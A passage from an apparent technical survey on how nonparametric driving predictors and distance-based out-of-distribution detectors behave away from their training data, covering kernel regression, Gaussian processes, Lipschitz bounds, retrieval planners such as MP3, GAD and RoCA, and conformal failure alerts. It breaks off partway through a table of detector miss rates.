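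## How do nonparametric driving predictors behave away from their data?

Most of the planners tested so far are neural networks, which combine all their training recordings into one set of weights. When one produces a path on an unfamiliar road, it is hard to tell which recordings influenced the path, or whether any resembled the current scene. A nonparametric predictor keeps the recordings and computes each answer from those near the query. MemoryDrivoR used this kind of lookup to drive from records of earlier visits to the same spot.

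### Three ways to answer from stored drives

Suppose the store holds $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. Each $x_i$ describes a situation with numbers such as the car's speed and its distance from the next junction, and $y_i$ is what the human driver did there, such as a braking force or a path over the next few seconds.

Nearest-neighbour prediction finds the $k$ stored situations closest to the query $x$ and averages their answers:

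$$\hat f_{\text{NN}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}(x)} y_i ,$$

where $\mathcal{N}(x)$ is the set of those $k$ neighbours. With $k = 1$, it copies the closest example. If the answers are manoeuvres such as "turn left" or "stop", a majority vote replaces the average.

Kernel regression uses every example but gives the near ones more weight. The weights come from a kernel $\kappa$, a function that measures how similar two situations are. The Gaussian kernel of width $h$ is $\exp(-d^2/2h^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the situations. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. The prediction is

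$$\hat f_{\text{KR}}(x) = \frac{\sum_i \kappa(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i \kappa(x, x_i)} .$$

A Gaussian process treats the unknown rule that links situations to actions as a random function. The engineer starts by assuming an average value $m$ and a variance for the action in every situation, and uses the kernel to specify how strongly the actions in two situations are related. The stored examples then update this assumption (the "prior") and yield both a prediction and a variance:

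$$\hat f_{\text{GP}}(x) = m + \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - m), \qquad s^2(x) = \kappa(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k} .$$

Here $\mathbf{k}$ lists the similarities between the query and each example, and $K$ is the table of similarities among the examples. These formulas are for noise-free recordings. Noisy recordings require adding the noise variance to the diagonal of $K$.

Nonparametric predictors appeal to safety engineers because each prediction can be traced to particular drives. After a crash, an investigator can look up the examples behind the decision and delete a bad one without retraining a network. These methods also compute distances or similarities to make each prediction, so they can measure how far the car's situation is from the data without extra computation.

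### A query far from the data

For example, a predictor might store only two demonstrations. At state 0 the driver did not brake, and at state 1 the driver braked with strength 2. The predictor uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1, and the car is now at state 5.

For kernel regression, the similarities to the two examples are about 0.0000037 and 0.00034. Both are negligible, but the formula divides by their sum, so only their ratio matters, which is about 90 to 1 in favour of the second example. The prediction is $2 \times 90/91$, or about 1.98. At state 10 it would be even closer to 2. As the state moves farther from the data, kernel regression copies the nearest example more closely, even though that example becomes less relevant.

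Far from its training examples, a Gaussian process with prior mean $m = 0$ and prior variance 1 predicts about 0.001 and keeps almost all of its prior variance. The examples have almost no influence at that distance, so the prediction is close to the mean the engineer assumed.

Both predictions are guesses, because two demonstrations at states 0 and 1 contain no information about state 5. Kernel regression in effect extends the last observed action indefinitely. The Gaussian process returns $m$, and would have predicted 2 if the engineer had set $m$ to 2. Its prediction of 0 is not a safe default, because here 0 means not braking. But the variance of the Gaussian process indicates that the data don't support its prediction, whereas kernel regression outputs 1.98 with no sign that the nearest example is far away. An engineer can get a similar warning from kernel regression by checking the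 sum of the weights before dividing by it. The sum is 0.00034 at state 5 and 1.6 at state 1.

The warning's reliability depends on the kernel. The table shows what happens between the two examples, and what happens at state 5 if the engineer chooses a kernel width of 5 instead of 1.

| Query and kernel width | Kernel regression | Gaussian process | Its variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0.5, width 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.03 |
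| State 5, width 1 | 1.98 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| State 5, width 5 | 1.09 | 6.71 | 0.19 |

With the wider kernel, the Gaussian process extends the rise from 0 to 2 into a trend and predicts a braking strength of 6.71 with fairly small variance. Only the assumption about how quickly the action varies has changed, not the demonstrations. Engineers usually fit the kernel width to their recordings, but those recordings can't show how quickly the right action varies in places they don't cover.

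The variance formula also doesn't contain the recorded actions $\mathbf{y}$, so once the kernel is fixed, the variance depends only on where the examples are, not on whether the drivers there agreed.

### How wrong can the nearest example be?

A limit on the error requires an assumption about the right action. Let $f(x)$ be the right action in situation $x$, and suppose that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. This is called a Lipschitz condition, and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant. Let $x_n$ be the nearest stored situation, at distance $d$, and suppose that the recorded action $y_n$ differs from the right one by at most $\eta$ because of noise. Then

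$$|f(x) - y_n| \;\le\; |f(x) - f(x_n)| + |f(x_n) - y_n| \;\le\; L\,d + \eta .$$

The first step holds because a detour through $f(x_n)$ cannot be shorter than the direct difference. The second applies the two assumptions.

In the braking example, $L$ must be at least 2, because the action changed by 2 over a distance of 1. If $L$ is exactly 2 and there is no noise, the prediction at state 1.1 is off by at most 0.2. At state 5, where the nearest example is 4 away, the error can reach 8, so the right action could be anywhere from −6 to 10, which is too wide a range to be useful.

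The same argument applies to every stored example, and combining them can narrow the range. *NSM Converges to a k-NN Regressor Under Loose Lipschitz Estimates* (Maddalena and Jones, 2020) studies nonlinear set membership, a method that does this. Without noise, the right action must lie between $y_i - L d_i$ and $y_i + L d_i$ for every example $i$, where $d_i$ is its distance from the query. The method predicts the midpoint of the range that satisfies all these limits. At state 0.5, with $L = 2$, the lower and upper limits both equal 1, so the prediction is exact. At state 5, the second example does not narrow the range, which is still −6 to 10. Combining examples therefore helps at states between them but does little when the car's state is beyond all of them on one side.

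### Yield-or-go decisions

The bound fails where the right action jumps from one value to another. For example, a careful driver waiting to turn across oncoming traffic might accelerate at 2 m/s² if the gap is at least 5 seconds and otherwise wait. Between gaps of 4.9 and 5.1 seconds, the right acceleration changes by 2 m/s² while the gap changes by only 0.2 seconds, so $L$ must be at least 10. Between gaps of 4.99 and 5.01 seconds, $L$ must be at least 100. The two gaps can be arbitrarily close together, so no finite $L$ is large enough.

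An engineer could assume a finite $L$ on each side of the decision boundary, but would then have to know where the boundary is, and drivers don't agree on that. If some drivers accept a gap of 4 seconds and others want 6, the stored data include both decisions for a gap of 5, and the noise term $\eta$ becomes as large as the jump between them.

Near the boundary, a nearest-neighbour predictor with $k=1$ may choose the wrong manoeuvre, but it will be one that a human carried out. Kernel regression and Gaussian processes blend the two manoeuvres, and a blended acceleration of 1 m/s² would take the car slowly into the path of the oncoming vehicle, which neither group of drivers did. This error cannot be detected from the variance of the Gaussian process, which is small wherever there are many recordings, as there are at a busy junction. A common workaround is to choose a manoeuvre first and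 average only the paths that belong to it. The jump then occurs in the choice of manoeuvre, which can still be wrong.

### Estimating $L$, and the danger of a low estimate

Nobody knows $L$ for human driving, so engineers have to estimate it. The obvious estimate is the steepest change between any two stored examples:

$$\hat L = \max_{i \ne j} \frac{|y_i - y_j|}{d(x_i, x_j)} .$$

Without noise, this estimate can never be too high, but it is often too low because a steeper change may lie between the examples or beyond them. In the braking example it is 2, and one more demonstration, with no braking at state 0.9, would raise it to 20. Maddalena and Jones note that most published estimation methods approach the true value from below. One statistical method avoids this, but it works only for a single variable and needs independent samples, whereas successive moments of a drive depend on one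 another. Noise can make the estimate much too high, because two nearly identical moments with slightly different steering can produce a very large ratio.

Underestimating $L$ is more dangerous than overestimating it. If $L$ is really 20 and the engineer uses 2, the error 4 units from the data could be 80, although the calculated limit would be 8. The engineer can't rule this out in advance, because recordings can prove that an estimate is too low but not that it is high enough.

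Engineers often multiply their estimate of $L$ by a safety factor for this reason. This widens the range of possible answers and makes the set-membership prediction cruder. At state 0.25, an $L$ of 2 gives a prediction of 0.5, a quarter of the way from the first example's answer to the second's. An $L$ of 4 gives 0, the nearest example's answer. Maddalena and Jones prove that the method approaches nearest-neighbour prediction as the assumed $L$ grows. The predictions then form flat regions with sudden steps between them, which makes them poorly suited to steering a car.

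Related work limits the $L$ of the learned policy itself. In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) use the size of the weights in each layer of a neural network to calculate a bound on how fast its output can change. They keep that bound near a chosen limit during training, so that a small sensor error can cause only a small change in the action. They tested the method on simulated walking robots and a balancing pole, not on driving.

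Such a limit is little evidence that a policy will act correctly on a new road, because it restricts how the policy behaves without measuring whether that behavior is right. For example, a policy that always drives straight ahead has an $L$ of zero. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict limit can prevent a policy from matching the expert. This would happen at a yield-or-go decision, because the policy can't switch actions as abruptly as the expert does. Their guarantee also assumes that the reward changes gradually with the situation, but a collision penalty changes it abruptly.

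### Retrieving paths in MP3 and GAD

Driving systems often take candidate paths from stored drives and have another component judge them. *MP3* (Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, 2021) describes a planner of this type that drives without a detailed stored map. It draws on about 150 hours of manual driving, grouped by the car's initial speed, acceleration and curvature (how tightly it was turning), with up to 3,000 representative paths in each group. During a drive, the planner looks up the group that matches the car's current motion and replays each stored pattern of acceleration and steering from the car's actual position. Neural networks predict the road layout and the movements of other road users from laser scans, and the planner picks the candidate that scores best on those predictions.

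With only three variables, the stored drives can cover the possible combinations. At ten steps per variable, three variables give 1,000 combinations, while ten would give 10 billion. Using so few variables also means that a new city rarely produces a query unlike those in the stored drives, because a car moving at 30 km/h in a gentle left bend produces the same query in Boston and in Singapore. The distance to the stored drives therefore doesn't indicate that a road is unfamiliar, and the risk from unfamiliar roads lies in the networks that interpret them.

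The test drives come from different places than the training drives, so the results are relevant to new roads. In five-second open-loop tests, 2.07% of MP3's plans hit another road user, compared with 5.18% for the best of five rival planners and 9.54% for plain imitation. MP3's plans left the road in 0.42% of cases, more often than those of three rivals.

In closed loop, MP3 completed 74% of 164 difficult scenarios without colliding, leaving the road, taking a wrong turn or moving into oncoming traffic. The best competing planner completed 23%. Casas and colleagues don't state whether these scenarios also lie on held-out roads. The planners differ in much more than retrieval, so the comparison can't show how much the stored paths contributed.

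Another of their experiments gives an idea of how much mistakes in reading the road affect driving. When the true map and route replaced the predicted ones, the success rate rose to 85%, and the average distance between road departures grew from 1,136 to 1,822 metres. But the average distance between collisions fell from 1,037 to 685 metres, perhaps because a car that keeps to its route has less freedom to swerve. Casas and colleagues give this explanation for a similar pattern in a related test.

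Sun, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *GAD-Generative Learning for HD Map-Free Autonomous Driving*, adapted this retrieval method for a production car in Shanghai and added an explicit cut-off. The distance between the car's current motion and a stored path is

$$D = |\Delta v| + 5\,|\Delta a| + 40\,|\Delta \kappa| ,$$

where $\Delta v$, $\Delta a$ and $\Delta\kappa$ are the differences in speed, acceleration and curvature, in metric units. The search returns every path with $D$ below 1. A speed difference of 1 m/s therefore counts as much as an acceleration difference of 0.2 m/s². These weights are engineering choices, and they determine what counts as "near". If no stored path meets the limit, the search returns nothing and other parts of the system have to supply the candidates. On the car's computer, a search took about 8 milliseconds on average.

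In open loop, the version of GAD that combined retrieved paths with simple geometric curves had the lowest collision rate over three seconds, 0.48%. A version whose network generates the paths had 0.52%, and Sun and colleagues give 0.97% for an MP3-style planner that uses only retrieved paths. These differences are weak evidence about new roads, because the paper describes no geographic split. Its 200,000 clips of 4.5 seconds each total 250 hours but come from only 15 hours of recordings, so many of them must overlap, and a random split would put almost the same moment in both training and test sets. The retrieval store may also include some of the human paths from the test clips, because Sun and colleagues built it by grouping about 200,000 human paths, the same number as the training and test clips combined, and keeping one representative of each group.

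A 30-kilometre road test doesn't settle how nonparametric predictors behave away from their data, because it consisted of laps of a single 3-kilometre loop and none of the versions in its results is marked as using retrieval. At junctions, the system also took its route from recorded human drives through the same junction. This works for a daily commute but leaves the car without a route for a turn nobody has recorded.

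### Gaussian processes for manoeuvres

In *Uncertainty-Aware Driver Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections*, Huang, McGill and colleagues (2019) describe how Tran and colleagues used Gaussian regression models to learn manoeuvres at intersections, choose the most likely one, and then predict the vehicle's path. Huang and colleagues object that engineers have to define and label the manoeuvres, which is difficult in cities with many road shapes. The objection is stronger for a new city, where a junction may require a manoeuvre that the engineers didn't define. They used a neural network instead and measured its error in metres, so their results don't show how either approach affects collisions.

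*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds a Gaussian process to an existing camera-based planner. The planner's network condenses the scene into a token, a list of numbers that describes the car's situation. RoCA stores 48 groups of 64 human-driven paths, with 16 groups each for left turns, right turns and driving straight on. Each path is paired with a token that the system learns during training. A small network chooses a manoeuvre by assigning the current scene to a group, and the Gaussian process then computes a path from that group's 64 examples.

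The assumed average $m$ is the group's average path, so far from its examples RoCA predicts something close to that path, such as an average left turn, whatever the shape of the junction. This is more sensible than predicting zero, but still a guess. The variance is calculated within the chosen group, so it doesn't account for the chance that the group is wrong. RoCA's predictions are also harder to trace than those of a plain lookup, because although the stored paths come from human drivers, the tokens beside them are learned in training and don't correspond to particular recorded scenes.

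### RoCA from Boston to Singapore and back

In RoCA's main cross-city test, the base planner is trained to match the Gaussian process's paths and then runs without it, so the deployed planner outputs no distance or variance. Yasarla and colleagues trained small versions of two planners, VAD and SparseDrive, on nuScenes recordings from one city and tested them in open loop on recordings from the other. The table gives the percentage of plans that collide with another vehicle.

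| Planner | Training | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | Standard, no local data | 0.430 | 0.224 |
| VAD | RoCA, no local data | 0.211 | 0.198 |
| VAD | Standard, then local human paths | 0.263 | 0.190 |
| VAD | RoCA, then local images only | 0.192 | 0.172 |
| VAD | RoCA, then local human paths | 0.178 | 0.169 |
| SparseDrive | Standard, no local data | 0.174 | 0.241 |
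| SparseDrive | RoCA, no local data | 0.154 | 0.156 |
| SparseDrive | Standard, then local human paths | 0.114 | 0.122 |
| SparseDrive | RoCA, then local images only | 0.132 | 0.115 |
| SparseDrive | RoCA, then local human paths | 0.096 | 0.104 |

RoCA lowered the collision rate in every like-for-like comparison. Its largest effect without local data was on VAD in Singapore, where the rate fell by half. SparseDrive's rate in Singapore fell from 0.174% to 0.154%, a change too small to mean much. The validation recordings from both cities contain about 6,000 moments in total. If all of them came from Singapore, the number of plans with collisions would fall from about ten to nine for SparseDrive and from 26 to 13 for VAD. The actual counts are smaller because Singapore supplies only some of the moments.

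The Singapore-to-Boston column needs particular caution because the paper reports identical figures for all scenes and for turning scenes alone. One set is probably a copying error. In a separate comparison with a different scoring method, RoCA still has lower collision rates in Boston, with 0.14% against 0.27% for VAD and 0.09% against 0.23% for SparseDrive, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the doubtful column.

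RoCA can also use the Gaussian process to predict the path directly, which takes 16 to 34 milliseconds per plan on a desktop graphics card. When the planners trained and tested on both cities, this reduced VAD's collision rate from 0.39% to 0.18% and SparseDrive's from 0.14% to 0.09%, better than using the process only as a teacher. But those tests used the standard nuScenes validation set, in which most of the streets also appear in the training data, and the main cross-city results leave this mode out. MP3 and RoCA both report collisions in places kept out of training, but MP3 used learned scores to choose among the stored paths, and RoCA used the Gaussian process only as a teacher before the test, so neither result shows how safely a nonparametric predictor would drive on a new road by itself.

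Yasarla and colleagues provide some evidence that the Gaussian process's variance is informative in a new city. They trained models further on the 5%, 10% or 15% of local scenes where the process was least certain, and compared this with training on a random selection of the same size. The uncertain scenes led to fewer collisions in all twelve comparisons, which covered both directions of transfer and training with and without RoCA. For example, after standard training on 15% of the Boston recordings, SparseDrive's collision rate was 0.126% with the selected scenes and 0.175% with random ones.

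High variance thus seems to identify scenes from which the planner has more to learn. The experiment didn't compare variance with collisions scene by scene, so it doesn't show whether high variance also identifies scenes where the planner is about to crash.

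## When does distance from the training data tell a car not to trust its policy?

High variance in RoCA's Gaussian process identified scenes from which a planner could learn, but a car on the road needs a rule for when to follow its policy and when to hand over to something else. One such rule is a distance threshold. The engineer chooses how to measure the current state's distance from the training data and sets a limit beyond which the car stops relying on its policy. This helps only if most of the policy's failures lie outside the limit and most of its successes lie inside.

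### When a learner should ask for help

Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, describe a program that learns to drive from a human teacher and asks for help when it needs it. Before each action, it runs two tests:

- The distance from the current state to the nearest demonstration must be less than three times the average nearest-neighbour distance within the dataset.
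- The classifier that picks the action must have a confidence above a set threshold.

The program acts alone only if the state passes both tests. Otherwise it pauses, the teacher supplies the right action, and the program adds that action to its data and retrains.

The distance test detects unfamiliar states, which resemble no demonstration, while the confidence test detects ambiguous states, where the teacher took different actions in similar situations. For example, the teacher may sometimes accept a 5-second gap in oncoming traffic and sometimes wait. That state is close to many demonstrations, so it passes the distance test, but the classifier can't separate the two actions, so its confidence is low.

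A car that checked only its policy's confidence would miss some unfamiliar states. Chernova and Veloso give the example of demonstrations arranged in a ring. Many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle, even though it is far from every demonstration.

The program sets the confidence threshold by holding some demonstrations out of training and averaging the classifier's confidence on the ones it misclassifies. It sets a separate threshold for each decision boundary, because a single value can be too strict in one region and too lax in another.

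The test used a simulated highway with three lanes and two shoulders. The learner's car traveled at 60 mph among cars doing 20 to 40 mph, and it could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. Its state consisted of its lane number and the distance to the nearest car in each of the three lanes. All versions began with the same 300 demonstrations. The collision rate was the percentage of time steps the car spent touching another car, and driving straight down the middle lane produced a rate of 30%.

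| How the demonstrations were chosen | Demonstrations | Final collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trying to anticipate what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Program's requests, one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Program's requests, several automatic thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher's corrections after mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Requests and corrections (the full method) | 703 | 0% |

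The full method needed 156 more demonstrations than the version that used only corrections, but asking for help reduced collisions during training by about a third, from 278 to 188. The version with automatic thresholds and no corrections had stopped asking for help by the end of its training but still collided, typically by merging too close to another car and touching its bumper.

The experiment is weak evidence about road safety. The final test lasted 1,000 steps at five steps per second, or a little over three minutes. The simulator paused whenever the program requested help, but real traffic would keep moving. The state contains nothing about the shape of the road, so the program could not detect that a road was unfamiliar. Chernova and Veloso report no results for a version without the distance test, so we don't know how much of the benefit came from that test.

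### A threshold from five demonstrations

As an example of the distance test, suppose that two numbers describe the state and that the demonstrations lie at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (3,1). The first four are each 1 away from their nearest neighbour, and the last is 2 away from (1,1). The average distance to the nearest neighbour is therefore 1.2, which makes the threshold 3.6. A car at (3,4) is 3 away from the nearest demonstration, so the test allows it to use the policy. A car at (6,4) is 4.24 away, so the test does not.

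| Change to the data | Threshold | First query, (3,4) | Second query, (6,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.00, trusted | 4.24, refused |
| Second feature multiplied by 10 | 3.6 | 30.00, refused | 30.15, refused |
| One demonstration added at (11,1) | 7.0 | 3.00, trusted | 4.24, trusted |

Recording the second feature in decimetres instead of metres multiplies its values by 10, although the car and the road stay the same. The threshold remains 3.6 because every demonstration still has its nearest neighbour along the first feature, but the first query is now 30 away from the nearest demonstration.

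The stray demonstration at (11,1) is 8 away from its nearest neighbour, which raises the average to 14/6 and the threshold to 7. The car now trusts its policy at (6,4), even though the stray demonstration is 5.83 away and isn't the nearest neighbour of that query. Because the same threshold applies everywhere, the car also trusts its policy at (−6,0), on the opposite side of the data. One stray demonstration can therefore make the car trust its policy in regions unrelated to that demonstration.

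In driving logs, the nearest neighbour of a frame is usually the frame just before or after it. Doubling the recording rate therefore roughly halves these distances and the threshold based on them, although the car has visited the same places. Storing every demonstration twice would reduce the threshold to zero. A sensible precaution is to look for each frame's nearest neighbour only among other drives.

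Even with these repairs, the factor of three is a rule for spotting outliers. Nothing connects it to a probability of collision.

### A trusted domain with a bound on the error

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, derive a distance limit from a bound on error. Their method applies to a learned model of a machine's motion. Given a state $x$ and a control $u$, such as a steering command, the true dynamics $f$ determine the next state, and the learned model $g$ predicts it. The trusted domain $D$ consists of all points within a radius $r$ of selected training samples, where each sample is a state together with a control. Everywhere in $D$,

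$$\|f(x,u) - g(x,u)\| \;\le\; L\, b_T + e_T = \epsilon .$$

Here $e_T$ is the largest error on the training samples in the domain, and $b_T$ is the greatest distance from any point in the domain to its nearest sample. This is the Lipschitz bound from the previous section, except that $L$ now limits how fast the model's error changes instead of how fast the right action changes. An accurate model can have a small $L$ even if the motion is complicated. In a one-dimensional illustration, $L$ is 0.19, $b_T$ is 0.36 and $e_T$ is 0.12, so the error anywhere in the domain is at most $0.12 + 0.19 \times 0.36 \approx 0.19$.

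The real system must also stay in the domain even when a prediction is off by the full $\epsilon$, so the planner accepts a state and control only if a training sample lies within $r - \epsilon$ of them.

To estimate $L$, Knuth and colleagues draw many batches of sample pairs, record the steepest change in error in each batch, and fit an extreme-value distribution to these values. The upper limit of that distribution, plus a margin, should exceed the true $L$ with a chosen probability $\rho$. The method needs three such constants, one for the error and two for parts of the learned model, so the full guarantee holds with probability at least $\rho^3$, or about 93% for their choice of $\rho = 0.975$. This probability is strictly correct only as the batches become infinitely large.

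The real system is guaranteed to stay within $\epsilon$ of the planned path at every step, so it hits nothing if the plan keeps at least that far from every obstacle. In simulation, a quadrotor (a small four-rotor aircraft) followed plans from 500 runs of the planner without a collision. A planner that ignored the trusted domain produced a plan that the quadrotor couldn't follow, and the quadrotor crashed.

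Staying close to the data was not enough without error correction. In a simpler two-dimensional test, plans that stayed in the domain ended an average of 0.04 units from the goal when the controller corrected errors along the way, and 12.4 units away when it didn't.

The guarantee of following the path doesn't transfer directly to a car, because it requires at least as many controls as state variables. A basic model of a car has two controls (steering and acceleration) but four state variables (two for position, plus heading and speed). The error bound could still apply.

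It also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and the same as when the samples were collected. A new site can break this assumption without taking the car out of the trusted domain. On a wet road, a given speed and steering angle move the car differently than on a dry road, but they are no further from the training samples. Checking the resulting motion could reveal the change. *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) tests during operation whether any allowed values of a model's unknown parameters could have produced the motion just observed.

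An accurate model of motion isn't enough to make a good driving policy, because it can predict where a car will be after running a red light without identifying that as a mistake.

### Warnings based on past failures

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) reverse the usual test in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. Their system raises an alert when the current state is close to a past failure, and treats distance from past failures as reassuring.

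A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one at the moment it becomes unsafe. This gives $N$ error states. For each of them, the system calculates $\alpha_i$, the distance to the nearest other error state. It then sorts these distances and uses the $k$-th smallest as the alert radius $r$, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

and $\epsilon$, which here has a different meaning from the error bound above, is the share of failures the engineer is willing to miss. The brackets mean rounding up. During operation, the system raises an alert whenever the state is within $r$ of any past error state.

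Suppose the five points in the earlier example were failures instead of demonstrations. Their nearest-neighbour distances are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, $k$ is 4.8 rounded up to 5, so $r$ is 2. A car at (2,2) is 1.41 from the nearest failure, so it triggers an alert. A car at (6,4) is 4.24 from the nearest failure, so it triggers no alert, even though no recordings of any kind are near it.

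The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds without knowing the distribution of the data. If a run ends in failure, the probability that the system gave no alert during it is at most $\epsilon$. This requires the new failure to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability, as with independent draws from one distribution. If nine old scores and one new score are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so the chance that it exceeds all the others is 1 in 10.

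The guarantee has several limits even where exchangeability holds:

- It is an average over possible sets of recorded failures, so a particular set can give a higher miss rate.
- The smallest miss rate it can promise is $1/(N+1)$. With 25 recorded failures, that is 3.8%, and a promise of 1% requires 99.
- An alert at the moment of failure counts as a success, because the proof uses only the last state of the run. For an earlier warning, the person labelling the runs has to stop them before the danger becomes unavoidable.
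- It doesn't limit false alarms. A system that raises an alert in every state never misses a failure.

Feldman and colleagues tested the method on simulated quadcopters. In one experiment, the controller had no information about four obstacles and crashed in 52% of its demonstration flights. They calibrated three kinds of score on 25 failures: distance to the nearest failure, distance to the nearest safe state, and the difference between those two distances. All three kept to the guaranteed miss rate, but the difference gave the fewest false alarms. Distance to the nearest safe state performed poorly on its own because a new starting point can be far from every recorded flight and still be safe.

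That result is a reason for caution about distance thresholds in cars, since most of them are based on distance from safe recordings. An operator who also has recorded failures, even a few dozen simulated ones, should use them. However, the evidence comes from a small flying robot in one room, and many more things can go wrong on a street.

### What a new site does to the guarantee

Failures in a new city need not resemble the recorded ones. Suppose that a fraction $\delta$ of them comes from a kind of failure that the recordings omit and that the rest follow the old distribution. Feldman and colleagues apply a known result to show that the miss rate is then at most

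$$\epsilon + \frac{N}{N+1}\,(2\delta - \delta^2).$$

With 25 recorded failures and a target of 5%, this gives a limit of 23% when a tenth of the failures are new. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit of 15%. The alert region is fixed before the car arrives, so replacing a tenth of the failures can add at most ten percentage points to the average miss rate. To use either limit, the engineer has to know $\delta$, which requires failures from the new city.

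A change in how often familiar failures occur is less serious. In one experiment, quadcopters could crash into obstacles in either half of a room. When at least a quarter of the recorded crashes came from each half, the miss rate stayed near the 5% target, even when all the test flights started in one half. When the recordings left out one half, the miss rate rose steeply as crashes there became more common. This suggests that, for a city launch, collecting many kinds of failure matters more than matching how often each one occurs locally.

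Changing the policy can also break exchangeability, because an updated planner may fail in different places. The recorded failures come from the old planner, so the engineer needs to recalibrate the threshold after each update.

Some methods try to correct for a shift while the car is driving. *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors as Forward Reachable Set Estimators* describes a monitor that uses conformal prediction to estimate the regions other road users may reach, then adjusts how cautious those regions are based on the predictor's recent performance. Such a monitor adjusts only after some bad predictions, so it offers less protection against a mistake at the first unfamiliar junction.

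### Which distance?

Changing the unit of one feature reversed a decision in the five-point example. Mahalanobis distance removes this problem by accounting for how much the features vary and how they vary together:

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the training data and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix. Multiplying a feature by 10 also changes $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and the effects cancel out. For the five demonstrations, (3,4) has a distance of 7.0 and (6,4) a distance of 7.3. The two queries are now almost equally far, because the second feature only ranged from 0 to 1 in the data and both queries have a value of 4.

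Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state is from the centre of the data, and the centre may be empty. If the demonstrations form a ring, the middle of the ring has a distance of zero. Driving data could have a similar gap. If half the recordings show hard left turns and half show hard right turns, the average is driving straight, which no recording shows. A nearest-neighbour distance would be large there, because no recorded state is nearby.

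The choice of features matters at least as much as the distance formula. MP3's lookup used only the car's speed, acceleration and curvature, so driving in a new city rarely registered as far from the training data. With raw camera images, even a familiar road can register as far away, because a change in the light alters every pixel. Most detectors for neural planners therefore measure distance in learned features, the few hundred numbers the network uses to summarize a scene.

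A network learns features that were useful in training, and may discard information that matters in a new place. WA-JEPA hardly changed its plan when the command at a T-junction was switched to the opposite turn. If the command has as little effect on its features, no distance threshold on those features could distinguish the two commands.

*RuleFuser* (2024) trains a planner so that familiar scenes fall in well-supported parts of its feature space. In the paper's illustration, scenes from Boston have high support, while scenes from Singapore have low support and get most of their plan from a rule-based planner. The weight given to each planner changes gradually instead of switching at a sharp cut-off, but the method still depends on unfamiliar scenes landing away from familiar ones in the feature space.

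In another experiment, Feldman and colleagues compared four ways of turning camera images into 400 features for a quadcopter flying through a gate. They fitted the warning system to 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights. Principal component analysis, a classical method that keeps the directions in which the images vary most, gave fewer false alarms than a neural network trained on the same flights or CLIP, a large pretrained image model. A version of principal component analysis that allows curved relationships did about equally well. A more powerful feature extractor therefore does not necessarily give a better threshold, at least with so little data.

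### Why many dimensions make distances less useful

Another weakness of distances is that, with 400 features, they can be nearly the same for all pairs of scenes. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the features are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared difference between two random scenes averages 2 per feature, or 800 in total, so a typical distance is about 28. These distances vary by only about 1 because the random differences average out over so many features. Even with 10,000 stored scenes, the nearest one to a familiar query is still about 25 away.

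The three-times rule sets the threshold at 75 (3 × 25). If all 400 features shifted by a similar amount, each would have to move by more than three standard deviations for the scene to exceed that threshold, so almost any scene would pass.

A large change in a single feature also barely changes the distance. If one feature moves by 10 standard deviations, perhaps because a child has stepped into the road, the squared distance rises by about 100, so the nearest-neighbour distance only goes from about 25 to 27. The feature that matters most for safety has no more influence on the distance than one that encodes the colour of the buildings.

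Real features are correlated, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than the number of features and the problem is less severe. Using fewer features helps if the important ones remain. Adding data helps slowly. Knuth and colleagues used 9 million training samples to cover a quadrotor's states and controls near hovering, a space with just 12 dimensions.

### How well do detectors work on driving planners?

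*Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) sorts out-of-distribution detectors into four groups, based on classification, density, distance or reconstruction of the input. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) use the planning model's own uncertainty. In *REDOUBT*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare several detectors on four learned planners in nuPlan: PlanTF, PLUTO, GameFormer and PlanScope.

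The paper's own system, also called REDOUBT, checks both the scene and the plan. For the scene, it estimates how probable the planner's learned features are under the training data. It uses flow matching, a technique that learns to transform a simple distribution gradually into a complicated one. Running the transformation backwards from a scene's features yields a probability density, and a low density means the scene is unfamiliar. REDOUBT combines this with a score for the planner's confidence in its candidate paths.

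A second network estimates the risk that the plan will lead to a collision and the risk that it will take the car off the road. Recorded driving has too few crashes to learn from, so the researchers used geometry to create training labels. They covered the car's outline with circles and measured the distance from each circle to obstacles and road edges along the planned path. Each circle that came too close added a penalty, and the network learned to predict which plans would have a penalty above a set limit.

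In the test of the scene check, the most common half of nuPlan's 73 scenario types, which account for 95% of the data, counted as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar scenes that each detector missed when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar scenes. The surrounding traffic reacted to the car.

| Detector | PlanTF | PLUTO | GameFormer | PlanScope | Average |
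|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 90.8 | 68.1 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 74.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.0 | 73.2 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 74.4 |
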